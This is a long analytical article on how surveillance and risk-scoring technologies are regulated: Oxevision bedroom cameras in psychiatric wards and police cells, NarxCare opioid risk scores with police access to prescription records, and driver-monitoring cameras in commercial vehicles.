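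Oxevision alerts staff to where patients are and what they are doing, for example when a patient has left the bed or has spent several minutes in the bathroom, where patients sometimes harm themselves. The system also records activity, and staff can open the live picture from a tablet or from a monitor in the nurses' station. None of this depends on the pulse and breathing readings, which Devanney's trust uses quite narrowly. Its nurses take them overnight to avoid waking low-risk patients who have agreed to it, or when staff cannot safely do a physical check on someone who is heavily sedated or in seclusion (locked alone in a room).

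### Police trials before medical review

In June 2016 Oxehealth and Hanwha Techwin, a Korean camera maker, exhibited the technology, then called Oxecam, in a mock police cell at a security trade fair in London. In its launch notice, *Revolution in safer custody*, Oxehealth treated mental health hospitals, police custody and prisons as one "secure room market". It said it had validated the technology at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford and field-tested it at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and with an unnamed police force.

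Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, correctly writes that the company originally marketed the system for detention settings, including police cells and prisons, but psychiatric hospitals were also part of the plan from the start. Function creep is therefore a poor description of this history, because the company did not take a product made for one setting into the other.

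Police and mental health trusts then adopted the system at about the same time. Oxford Health, a mental health trust, installed it in six rooms of a men's ward in 2017, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Devon and Cornwall Police installed it in 2019. That year South London and Maudsley, another trust, put it in a seclusion room and a unit that housed a single patient. Oxehealth had also obtained European accreditation for the vital-signs software as a medical device. In March 2020 it asked the FDA to classify the software through the De Novo route, for devices with no earlier equivalent, and the agency granted the request in March 2021.

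Oxehealth's claims for the technology became more modest. In 2016 it promised "constant monitoring" that would raise the alarm when someone needed help, whereas scheduled manual checks might come too late. The product it submitted to the FDA took occasional readings, and only in places where staff already carried out regular checks.

### What the FDA reviewed

The FDA's decisions have no legal force in England, but they are useful here because the agency publishes its reasoning, whereas the private organisations that assess devices for the European market generally do not.

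According to the FDA's summary of the 2021 decision, which Innolitics republishes, Oxehealth tested the software on 60 adults aged 18 to 81, recruited to cover the full range of skin colour, body mass and age in the US census. Each wore a standard contact monitor for comparison. The FDA measured accuracy by the root mean square difference, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. The difference was 1.81 beats a minute for pulse, against a target of under 3, and 1.17 breaths a minute for breathing, against a target of under 2. Allowing for chance, the true figures were unlikely to be above 2.19 and 1.33.

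As with Apple's electrocardiogram app, these figures cover only the attempts that produced a result. Even when participants were still, only 73% of attempts produced a breathing rate, and even when they were still with skin showing, only 58% produced a pulse rate. The FDA considered this a worst case, because the protocol required readings at fixed times, whatever the participant was doing. Hospitals outside the United States had reported using the device mostly on patients who were resting, asleep or dying. A missing reading does little harm if a nurse then goes into the room, which is presumably one reason the FDA insisted that the software not be the only check on anyone's health.

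The indications for use restrict the software's purpose more than its location. Trained staff may use it in single rooms in "hospitals, general care and secured environments", provided there is professional healthcare oversight and a system of regular checks. It is not for people who need critical care or continuous monitoring. The FDA thought it would be "especially valuable" in isolation rooms, secure facilities and psychiatric wards, where touching a patient can be risky for both patient and staff. A police cell with a nurse on call would arguably qualify, so an American police force that bought the software might be using it as cleared.

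The FDA listed three risks: software errors, staff misreading the result, and cameras or other equipment failing to supply good enough images. The harm in each case was delayed or incorrect treatment. The agency mentioned intrusion only as something the device would reduce by replacing bedside checks, and cited surveys in which patients at a hospital outside the United States preferred contactless checks because they could sleep through them. It did not discuss whether patients could refuse the camera or who else might see the picture, which was consistent with its legal task.

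In August 2025 the FDA cleared a new version that lowered the minimum age from 18 to 12, added a display of trends over 24 hours and raised the maximum breathing rate it could measure from 31 to 39 breaths a minute. The supporting study had 30 participants, who breathed in time to a metronome to cover the whole range. In February 2026 the FDA cleared another version, for adults only, which differed from an earlier one because it ran on a newer operating system.

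### One cleared function in a larger system

The American clearances cover only part of what a trust or police force gets when it installs Oxevision:

| Function | What staff can do with it | Covered by the FDA's clearances? |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse and breathing check | Take a reading from outside the room | Yes, since 2021 |
| Pulse and breathing trends | Look back over 24 hours | Yes, since 2025 |
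| Live video | Watch the room from a tablet or monitor | Only as a step in taking a reading |
| Location and activity alerts | Learn that someone has moved or stayed in one place | No |
| Recordings | Review an incident afterwards | No |

This division follows from American law. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, the FDA may not regulate a software function that is not a medical device just because it is in the same product as one that is. It may consider the non-device function only for its effect on the device function. This is sensible for a smartwatch, whose calendar doesn't need FDA review just because the watch also has a heart monitor.

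The rule works less well for a camera in a bedroom, because a patient cannot remove it, while a watch wearer can ignore the heart app or take the watch off. The pulse reading requires the camera, which collects video continuously, according to the FDA's 2025 summary. Once a hospital has installed it to take an occasional pulse, the alerts and the live view need little more equipment. Staff at Devanney's trust use the function with the most medical evidence behind it occasionally, but the movement alerts have no such limit.

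The medical status of one function can also affect how people see a product's other functions. The leaflet that Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys gave to its first patients first described Oxevision as "a medical device" that measures pulse and breathing, and only then mentioned that it lets staff know where patients are in their rooms. Nothing in the leaflet was false, but a patient could easily have assumed that a regulator had assessed the tracking too.

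Device status probably made the system easier to buy as well, but this is hard to prove. The trust's August 2019 business case listed its aims as better safety, quality and patient experience, and relief for staff through "saving clinical time". It also forecast that fewer enhanced observations, in which staff watch a high-risk patient closely, would reduce spending on temporary staff. Any hospital would want a supplier's figures for a business case, but Oxehealth is named as a co-author of this one, so it apparently helped write the trust's argument for buying its product.

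### In police cells

Devon and Cornwall Police was the first force in the country to trial and adopt Oxevision. In August 2023 the force said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that some cells in four of its six custody centres had the system. Custody officers and the force's contracted healthcare staff could use it. The force had not assessed its effect on different groups of people, as public bodies often do to meet their equality duties. It had no written policy available, though it had briefed and trained staff and was reviewing its procedures. It had no leaflet for detainees, who saw only the signs saying that CCTV operates throughout the building.

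The Metropolitan Police, which covers London, was running a pilot in one custody suite in July 2024. It too had no material for detainees and planned to consider equality when it implemented the system. It withheld its data protection assessment, its policies and its records of any trials, saying that publishing them would weaken its bargaining position with suppliers. The person making the request had asked about an evaluation at the Wood Green custody centre in 2015 or 2016, so the force may have been testing the technology before its commercial launch.

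Police want the system for safety reasons. A drunk detainee can choke or stop breathing between visits, and an officer looking through a hatch may not be able to tell deep sleep from unconsciousness. Police rules in England and Wales require officers to visit detainees hourly, and to visit and rouse intoxicated ones at least every half hour. A breathing rate from the camera could supplement those visits, particularly when opening the door would be dangerous.

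In 2016 Oxehealth went further, saying that 30 people had died in police custody and 256 in prisons in England and Wales in 2015, and that the right technology might have prevented these deaths. That is too sweeping, because many people who die in prison have been ill for a long time. The argument is stronger for police cells, where detention is short and intoxication is common. But if the police version works like the one on Devanney's wards, it does not alert anyone when breathing slows, and would help only if an officer happened to take a reading at the right moment.

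The 2021 evidence for Oxevision's accuracy was weakest for some of the detainees Devon and Cornwall Police most want to monitor. On advice from its healthcare provider, the force told staff that those likely to benefit most include people who are intoxicated, dependent on alcohol, at risk of self-harm, or living with moderate to severe heart disease. The FDA's 2021 summary says that people with known irregular heart rhythms should not use the device, and that accuracy may fall when the pulse is above 110 beats per minute, because the study included nobody with a raised pulse. Serious heart disease often comes with irregular rhythms, and alcohol withdrawal often raises the pulse. The American labelling does not bind British police, and the claimed limit rose to 130 in later versions. The Metropolitan Police has withheld its trial records, so outsiders cannot see how the system performed on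 its detainees.

Privacy is a weaker objection to Oxevision in a police cell than in a hospital bedroom, since cells usually have cameras already. But Oxevision also gives police information about detainees' health. Neither force mentions using the readings for anything except detainees' safety, and I know of no case in which an officer used them to judge, for example, whether a suspect had taken drugs.

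### Evidence from the wards

The clinical case for remote checks rests on the problems with physical ones. On many wards a nurse looks through the window in a patient's door every 15 to 30 minutes, all night. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, a study of one high-secure hospital, says that staff can miss an incident or a decline in health between checks, that physical checks can be unsafe for staff, and that repeated checks cause insomnia, which researchers have linked to agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour. When campaigners criticised the study, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) replied in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* that they had also reported patients' paranoia and anxiety.

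There is little research on whether Oxevision works. A health minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Oxevision* (2025) that NHS England had commissioned a review of the evidence. That systematic review, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, published in BMC Medicine, found too little evidence that surveillance technologies on wards were achieving what hospitals had adopted them for, such as better safety or lower costs. The reviewers rated two Oxevision studies as low in quality and noted conflicts of interest in both. In one, 67% of patients on a women's ward and 76% on a men's ward had consented to the system. In the other, staff used it steadily over four weeks, and some acted as "sensor champions" to make sure that each night shift had training. These results provide little evidence about whether patients were safer.

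The maker's evidence is mainly counts of incidents. Laura Cozens, its head of patient safety, told the Lampard Inquiry in October 2025 that in 1,774 incidents the system had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm, and that it had also prevented falls on a dementia ward. In June 2026 the company told Williamson that on the Essex trust's wards alone Oxevision had flagged 935 ligature incidents, in which a patient has tied something that could strangle them, and 436 other self-harm incidents. It added that unmonitored bedrooms expose vulnerable patients to "immediate, severe risks".

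Some of those alerts may well have saved lives. The totals don't show how many, because nobody knows how often staff on an ordinary round would have found the patient in time, or how often the camera missed someone. A fair test would compare serious injuries and deaths on similar wards with and without the system.

Critics point to deaths on wards that had Oxevision, and Williamson links it to at least four. Nina Ali, the lawyer for Elise Sebastian's family, says staff in Essex muted the alerts and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes before they found her unresponsive. Sophie Alderman, 27, who feared being spied on, killed herself in August 2022 while under Oxevision monitoring at a hospital in Rochford, Essex. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says the camera worsened her daughter's paranoia and that nobody responded to its alert. Both accounts appear in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for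 monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

These cases suggest that Oxevision could do harm if staff who expect an alert check patients less often and then miss the alert. They do not prove that wards with cameras have more deaths than wards without them. Trusts generally tell staff that Oxevision does not replace observations, and East London, which uses it only in seclusion areas, describes an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation". That instruction is hard to reconcile with the business case at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, where part of the expected saving came from fewer enhanced observations.

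### Consent

Trusts have differed widely on whether patients may refuse. Oxford Health keeps the camera off until a patient agrees, but clinicians can turn it on for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide if they judge monitoring to be in the patient's best interests. In an early report, the trust complained about the supplier's lack of openness and said it had twice suspended testing, but it now has the system in 25 of its 26 mental health wards. East London has no standard process for asking for consent. Its director of nursing says that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss it, and that asking every time could delay monitoring and worsen their distress.

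One Essex patient, known as Miss B, complained to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles unresolved complaints about the NHS. The ombudsman partly upheld her complaint in April 2026, finding that the Essex trust had not sought her consent, had told her too little about the system, had not switched the camera off when she asked, and had kept poor records of how staff used it in her care. The ombudsman said the camera had worsened her anxiety and fear, and told the trust to pay her £925. The trust apologised and said it was changing its consent policies. Rachel Harger, a solicitor for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, expects other trusts to face similar complaints. She also argues that consent cannot justify filming that has no clear clinical reason.

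The fullest reversal was at the North East London trust, which tried Oxevision in seclusion rooms in 2021 and extended it to bedrooms from 2023. Its first procedure did not require consent, but by October 2023 the default in bedrooms was "off" and patients had to opt in. The trust reviewed the system when the contract came up for renewal in 2025. The reviewers found too little evidence that it met its aims, little evidence that patients' consent was informed and free from coercion, and significant safety concerns. They recommended removing it from bedrooms and phasing it out of seclusion rooms and section 136 suites. These suites are places of safety where police bring people they detain under section 136 of the Mental Health Act because they seem to be in a mental health crisis.

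The trust acted on the first recommendation for most of its wards. But in January 2026, an internal paper on monitoring vital signs in seclusion and section 136 rooms recommended keeping the cameras in those rooms, with tighter governance. The cameras there are still in use and on by default.

There is a medical argument for using Oxevision in seclusion rooms. Sedative injections can slow a patient's breathing dangerously, and a patient who has just been violent may not let anyone near enough to count breaths. The pulse and breathing check, the function with the most evidence, is therefore most useful in seclusion. Secluded patients also have the least chance to refuse monitoring. South London and Maudsley, which used the system in similar settings, reported no problems and stopped using it in 2022 only because it no longer used the rooms.

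### The regulators and the Lampard Inquiry

NHS England wrote to trusts about these systems in September 2023. In February 2025 it published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which grew partly out of a project on camera monitoring. The eight principles are meant to help hospitals decide whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way to care for a patient. A few weeks earlier, the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (2025) had asked for more. It said that hospitals should not use such technology in a blanket way, and called for independent research and for safeguards that include consent where appropriate. In its response to NHS England's principles, the National Survivor User Network, a charity led by people who have used mental health services,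 called them "vague and disappointing" because they do not oblige trusts to do anything.

Evidence to the Lampard Inquiry in October 2025 weakened the position of both the company and its customers. Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, Cozens answered "Possibly, yes". The next day, according to NSUN, the Essex trust accepted that staff might be misusing the system, both there and at every other trust that had it. Weaver (2026) reported in *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms* that in June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was investigating the company behind Oxevision. Weaver wrote that 40% of mental health trusts had the system, whereas the inquiry had heard in 2025 that half did. Some trusts may have dropped it since, or the figures may have been calculated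 differently.

Campaigners did much of the work that led to this scrutiny. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), Stop Oxevision, a group of people with experience of psychiatric wards, says its review of trusts led NHS England to refer ten of them to the Care Quality Commission, the care regulator. The group accuses official bodies of passing responsibility to one another for years, and it printed a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work. The complaint has some merit, because no regulator was responsible for deciding whether a camera should be in a patient's bedroom at all. Device regulators look at the accuracy of the readings, the Information Commissioner looks at the data, and the care regulator looks at the ward.

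On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families urged the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision in psychiatric wards across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). Lampard had said she would make interim recommendations if she found problems that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026).

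A suspension on those terms would not apply to police cells. NHS England's principles cover mental health inpatients, as does CQC's *Brief guide* (2025), the care regulator's guidance for its inspectors. Police forces can decide for themselves whether to use the cameras, as Devon and Cornwall did in 2019, when its senior officers approved a proposal that weighed the benefits to detainees' safety against the cost.

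## Opioid risk scores and police access to prescription records

All fifty US states have authorised databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, that record who receives controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers, sedatives and stimulants. Each time a pharmacy dispenses one of these drugs, it reports the drug, quantity, date, patient and prescriber to the state. States built the databases mainly to enforce drug laws, and most doctors started using them much later.

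Law professor Jennifer Oliva traces the history of state prescription monitoring in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022). In 1914, New York made pharmacists report prescriptions for opioids and cocaine, and California set up its programme in 1939 under its Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement. The early programmes used carbon-copy forms and covered only the most tightly controlled drugs. In the 2000s the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) funded electronic versions, and 27 states adopted a programme between 2000 and 2010. No state required doctors to check the records before prescribing until 2007.

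### How NarxCare scores a patient

NarxCare is software that calculates scores from a patient's records in one of these databases. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy developed an early version, which Appriss Health, now called Bamboo Health, acquired in 2014. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use NarxCare. The company also runs the databases themselves for more than 40 states and territories.

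NarxCare gives each patient four scores between 000 and 999. Three of them, the Narx Scores, cover narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), the software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over periods of 60 days to two years. It converts each count to a number from 0 to 99, roughly the patient's rank among everyone in the state's database, and takes a weighted average in which dose has the most weight. This average gives the first two digits of each Narx Score, and the number of active prescriptions gives the third.

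Bamboo Health gives an example of how it calculates the narcotic score, using a patient who has had 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years. The patient's ranks average 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 57 for overlaps and 0 for sedatives. Dose is counted three times, overlaps twice and the others once, which gives an overall average of 63. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, which is two, so the score is 632.

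Bamboo acknowledges that a high dose from one doctor can produce the same middling score as a low dose from many doctors. Someone who takes only sedatives also gets a small narcotic score, because Bamboo wants to remind clinicians that sedatives and narcotics are dangerous together. A patient who has never taken an opioid can therefore have a narcotic score.

The fourth number, the Overdose Risk Score, comes from a statistical model. Its developers compared more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of accidental overdoses between 2013 and 2016 with 500,000 patients who had taken controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) lists the newer version's ten inputs and their weights. The largest weights are for past treatment for opioid addiction (30%), the number of high-risk prescriptions in the past year (19%), being male (16%) and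 the number of pharmacies used (10%). In one of the company's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only prescription in the past year was for testosterone scores 320 because of his age and sex.

A patient who seeks addiction treatment with buprenorphine or methadone can end up with a higher risk score, even though the treatment lowers the risk of overdose. The weight given to treatment may still be statistically sound, because people with a history of addiction are more likely to overdose than most patients.

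Clinicians see the scores in the patient's electronic record or in the pharmacy's system, and many hospitals put the Narx Scores next to vital signs such as blood pressure. The Overdose Risk Score appears below an arc with the label "below average", "average" or "above average". A patient gets the "above average" label if their score is higher than those of 75% of about three million patients in one mid-Atlantic state. The label would therefore have applied to about a quarter of those patients, nearly all of whom were at little risk of dying from an overdose.

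The company has changed its account of what this score means. A leaflet for Florida patients, Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, said the score "corresponds to a patient's risk of unintentional overdose". The 2023 overview called it an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death. The 2024 manual says the score does not predict who will die of an overdose, and measures only how closely a patient resembles people who did. A busy pharmacist is unlikely to notice the difference, particularly as the software still displays the name "Overdose Risk Score".

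### The 2023 petition to the FDA

No medical regulator reviewed NarxCare before states and pharmacies adopted it. According to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device*, Bamboo says NarxCare is "expressly exempt from FDA regulation" because it makes no clinical recommendations and only helps clinicians decide. The company is relying on the exclusion for decision-support software. Its manual says the Overdose Risk Score gives no "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", which closely follows the FDA's 2022 guidance on which software qualifies.

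In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit that works to prevent addiction, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device. It asked for a warning letter, a mandatory recall and a notice telling clinicians not to use the scores, as Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The center argued that the software had changed how doctors practise and had deprived patients of treatment they needed. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist at the center, added that doctors could not override a score without knowing what had gone into it. His point is legally strong because the exclusion from device regulation applies only if a clinician can independently check the basis for a recommendation.

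The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 as "not within the scope" of its petition process. According to Inside Health Policy, the agency said it would investigate but that a petition could not bring about enforcement action. The rejection therefore left open whether NarxCare is a medical device, and the FDA does not appear to have announced any action since.

*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) argues that NarxCare is a device, because FDA guidance treats software that gives a risk score for a disease or condition as one. Bamboo can reply that it now publishes the inputs and their weights, and that clinicians can see the same prescriptions in the patient's record. The FDA might also hesitate to regulate NarxCare. Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer quoted by Axios, said that doing so could bring the agency into conflict with state laws, since the software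 runs on state programmes.

Oliva wrote that the scores drew on patients' criminal records and histories of sexual trauma, which would probably penalise Black patients and women. Appriss once said its software could take in criminal histories and medical claims, and in 2022 the California Society of Addiction Medicine complained that this contradicted the company's later statement that it used only the state databases. Bamboo says NarxCare has never contained such data, and its published lists of inputs include none. Oliva's objection to counting pharmacies and prescribers is stronger, because cancer patients often have several specialists and patients whose doctors retire have to find new ones.

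### State laws in place of an approval

NarxCare had no FDA clearance to help sell it, but state laws created demand. According to Oliva, more than half of the states require prescribers to check the prescription database in at least some circumstances. Bamboo notes in its manual that opening the records through NarxCare can satisfy these laws.

The laws require doctors to check prescription records but generally do not mention scores. In states that have bought NarxCare, the scores appear with the records, so doctors who comply with the law see both. A legislature could therefore require this useful check without considering whether the scores were accurate.

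In August 2022 Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain, went to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana. She told KFF Health News for *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* (2023) that a nurse practitioner refused her narcotics because her Narx Score was too high. Bamboo tells clinicians not to use its information as the sole reason for refusing a drug. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which advises doctors to check the databases, has warned that some practices have dismissed patients because of what they found there.

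### How accurate the scores are

Bamboo publishes three main measures of the Overdose Risk Score's accuracy. Recall is the share of people who died of an overdose that the score flagged. Specificity is the share of everyone else that it left unflagged, and precision is the share of flagged people who died of an overdose. The older version had 75% precision in the state that supplied its training data and 52% in a second state. For the newer version, the company reports 75% recall, 73% specificity and 73% precision in that second state.

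The precision of 73% holds only if half of the people tested had died of an overdose. The second state's sample contained about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not. At the same recall and specificity, about 3% of the people flagged in that sample would have died, rather than nearly three in four.

The manual's breakdown by score is less favourable. In the second state, about 300 of the 400 people who died had scored 300 or more, but so had about 20,000 of the 31,200 who did not die. These counts are hard to reconcile with a specificity of 73%. In the training state, the odds of an overdose death were 182 times as high for people who scored 500 to 599 as for people who scored below 200. In the second state, they were only about five times as high for people who scored 500 or more. This is likely due in part to illicit opioids, which the databases do not record and which now cause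 a far larger share of the deaths than in 2016, when the training data ended.

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the older model from its published inputs, using California's database and a large set of insurance claims. Their versions had precision between 1% and 32%, compared with the 75% Bamboo reported. They suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or that its training sample may have had a flaw. The comparison is loose because California's database does not record overdoses, so they used the start of addiction treatment instead. Much of the gap probably arises because only about 1% of their California patients had the outcome, whereas Bamboo's 75%, like its later 73%, is consistent with a sample in which half had died.

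In 2026, Stephanie Hooker and colleagues published a larger test of a comparable product, the opioid risk score that Epic, a medical records software company, offers to primary care doctors. For *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, they checked the score against the records of 704,764 patients. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of the patients overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder, meaning addiction or a similar problem. The score had flagged 185 of those 2,362.

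The following table scales those results to 10,000 patients. It also shows what would happen if NarxCare's newer score performed as well as Bamboo says it does, in a population with the same number of cases.

| Of 10,000 patients | Epic's score, as measured | NarxCare's score, at its reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Have an overdose or a diagnosis | 34 | 34 (assumed) |
| Flagged | 38 | About 2,715 |
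| Flagged, but have neither | 35 | About 2,690 |
| Missed | 31 | About 9 |

The NarxCare column is only a rough guide. The company's score concerns overdose deaths, which are rarer than the events Hooker's team counted, but people with controlled prescriptions are at greater risk than the average primary care patient. Even so, a score that flags more than a quarter of patients to find 25 of the 34 cases will be wrong for 99% of the people it flags. Epic's score flags hardly anyone, so it raises far fewer false alarms but misses most of the cases.

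Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged patients. A false alarm does little harm if it leads a doctor to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. But if pharmacists refuse prescriptions because of the flags, thousands of people could lose treatment to prevent very few deaths. Sudden cuts in dose can also cause withdrawal and raise the risk of suicide.

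Even a better model may mostly flag patients who never develop opioid use disorder. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (2026) describes a research model that its developers tested on patients of a separate health system. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, 2.5% developed the disorder. That is about four times the average rate, but 39 in 40 of these patients did not develop it.

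Little evidence exists about how NarxCare affects patients. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score, all on small groups in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, but no better than simpler warning signs. Nobody had tested whether using it reduced overdoses. The veterans' health service developed its own tool, STORM, and tested it on 1.1 million patients. It then required staff to review the care of the patients with the highest scores, introducing the rule across hospitals in a randomised order. Patients subject to mandatory review were about a fifth less likely to die over the next four months. This is good evidence that a risk score can help, but STORM also suggests safer treatment options, and the hospitals had to act on them.

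### Evidence that monitoring works

The case for the databases is stronger than the case for the scores. A doctor who cannot see what other doctors have prescribed may unknowingly add a sedative to a high dose of opioids. The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey found in 2018 that databases had no effect when doctors could choose whether to check them. They found that laws requiring doctors to check cut the share of Medicare patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by more than 15%.

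In 38 states, laws requiring checks, combined with laws regulating pain clinics, reduced overdose deaths by 12% between 2006 and 2013, according to *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025). Researchers have found less benefit from the databases alone. *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* finds that, between 1999 and 2008, the risk of overdose death after a database began was lower in three states, unchanged in 11 and higher in 17. Few doctors had to use the databases in those years, and states with worsening drug problems may have been quicker to set them up. Some critics think that restricting prescriptions pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl, which would also explain some of the increased risk.

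Supporters of scoring also argue that it could replace cruder rules. After the CDC issued prescribing guidelines in 2016, blanket limits on dose and supply followed, and doctors worried that patients in pain were going without treatment. *Evaluating the validity and performance of a modifiable prediction model* (2026) tests a model designed for the state databases and suggests that such tools could allow more individual decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an overdose-risk flag in primary care. The trial's main outcome is a change in prescribing practices, so it may not show whether the flag reduces overdoses.

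### Police access to the records

Police can obtain a patient's prescription history without seeing any score. Many states give the records to investigators who have an open case. Others, including Oregon, New Hampshire, Utah and Minnesota, require a warrant or a court order.

In 2013, a Utah detective investigating the theft of morphine from ambulances searched the prescription records of 480 fire department employees. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription offences but later dropped the charges. Utah began requiring a warrant for such searches in 2015. The two men sued, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the detective was immune because the law had not clearly required a warrant at the time.

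State rules have not stopped the DEA from obtaining prescription records. Under the Controlled Substances Act, DEA officials can demand records relevant to a drug investigation by issuing an administrative subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval. If a state refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

Oregon refused to give the DEA prescription records without a court order, which state law required. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the DEA needed a warrant, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2017. It held that the federal subpoena power overrides Oregon's law, and it did not decide whether the Constitution requires a warrant. In 2022 another appeals court addressed that question in a New Hampshire case. It ruled that patients cannot reasonably expect prescription records to be private, because federal and state governments regulate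 and inspect them so closely.

The US Supreme Court has not ruled on warrantless DEA access to prescription records. In 1977 it unanimously allowed New York to keep a computer file of patients who received the most tightly controlled drugs, partly because the state had safeguards against disclosure. Opponents of warrantless access point to a 2018 decision in which the court required a warrant for mobile phone location records, even though a phone company held them. For now, a state's warrant law can protect patients from local police but probably not from the DEA.

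### Software that picks out prescribers

Investigators also analyse prescribing data to decide which doctors to look at. In 2017 the Justice Department set up a unit to find doctors who prescribed far more opioids than their peers or whose patients had died soon after receiving a prescription. Qlarant, a Maryland company, sells algorithms that flag prescribers and says they can draw on court records, insurance claims and property records as well as drug monitoring data. It lists the FBI and the DEA among its partners. Its chief technology officer told KFF Health News that people make the final decisions, that the algorithms make some errors and that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed them.

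Qlarant's algorithms are separate from NarxCare, whose manual says the Overdose Risk Score "is not intended for use by law enforcement agencies or activities". Bamboo adds that states decide who can see database information, so the manual's statement does not bind a police force that has access. There is little evidence that police use the patient scores. In the most direct account, Webster told Anson that he had reviewed the records of a doctor accused of improper prescribing "totally based on a risk score". Webster did not name the doctor or say which score.

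The Center for U.S. Policy says prescribers worry that the DEA will treat them as "over-prescribers" if they give opioids to someone with a high risk score. That worry might lead a doctor to refuse the patient even if no officer would ever have seen the score.

Flagging doctors has a similar problem to flagging patients, because pain specialists have good reasons to prescribe more opioids than most doctors. Lesly Pompy, a pain and addiction specialist in Monroe, Michigan, believes data systems contributed to the case against him. Local and federal officers raided his office in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his licence a year later, and prosecutors charged him in 2018 with fraud and illegally distributing opioids. A jury acquitted him of all charges in January 2023.

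The Supreme Court had by then made such convictions harder to obtain, ruling in Ruan v. United States (2022) that prosecutors must prove a doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. Unusual numbers alone are therefore unlikely to be enough to convict. The ruling does not stop investigators from using those numbers to open a case, or a state from suspending a doctor's licence before trial.

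## Driver-monitoring cameras in commercial vehicles

The United States and the European Union both permit cameras that watch drivers for tiredness and distraction, on grounds of road safety, whereas NarxCare spread without any regulator's approval. The American permission covers where on the windscreen a company may mount the camera, and footage from American cabs now affects drivers' pay and sometimes their jobs. The European permission covers what the system may do with its data, and the warning systems that EU law requires in new vehicles must not share their data outside the system.

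### How the cameras work

A typical unit points a small camera at the driver's face and lights the face with infrared so that the camera also works at night. In each frame, software finds points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids. From these it estimates how far the eyes are open, which way the head is facing and where the driver is looking.

A common measure of drowsiness is the share of the last minute or so in which the eyelids were at least 80% closed. A tired driver's eyes close slowly and stay shut for longer than in a blink, which raises this share. Developers check such measures against the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The software detects distraction by timing how long the driver's gaze or head stays turned away from the road. When either measure passes a threshold, the unit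 beeps, speaks or shakes the seat.

The software tracks drivers' eye and head movements, which are imperfect signs of attention. A driver lost in thought may stare straight ahead, and one checking a mirror may look distracted.

None of this requires the data to leave the vehicle, but many fleet cameras also save a short clip around each alert and upload it with footage from road-facing lenses.

### The American windscreen rule

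The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates lorries and buses, became involved because of a rule against blocking the driver's view. Antennas and similar devices had to sit within six inches of the windscreen's top edge and outside the area the wipers sweep. Cameras need clean glass, so companies asked for exemptions to mount them inside that area. FMCSA can grant an exemption if vehicles would probably be at least as safe as under the rule.

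FMCSA granted the first exemptions for video recorders in spring 2009, to the coach company Greyhound and the camera maker DriveCam, now called Lytx, and renewed them every two years. In 2015 Congress told the agency to make such exemptions permanent, which it did in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Windshield-Mounted Technologies* (2016). The agency skipped public comment because Congress had left it no discretion, and it did not expect the rule to generate much public interest.

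Congress's definition of "vehicle safety technology" included any "performance or behavior management system", and FMCSA had listed "identification and remediation of risky driving behaviors" among the benefits of the early recorders. Correcting drivers was therefore part of the permitted purpose from the start rather than function creep. Pay and discipline are harder to classify because the rule does not mention them.

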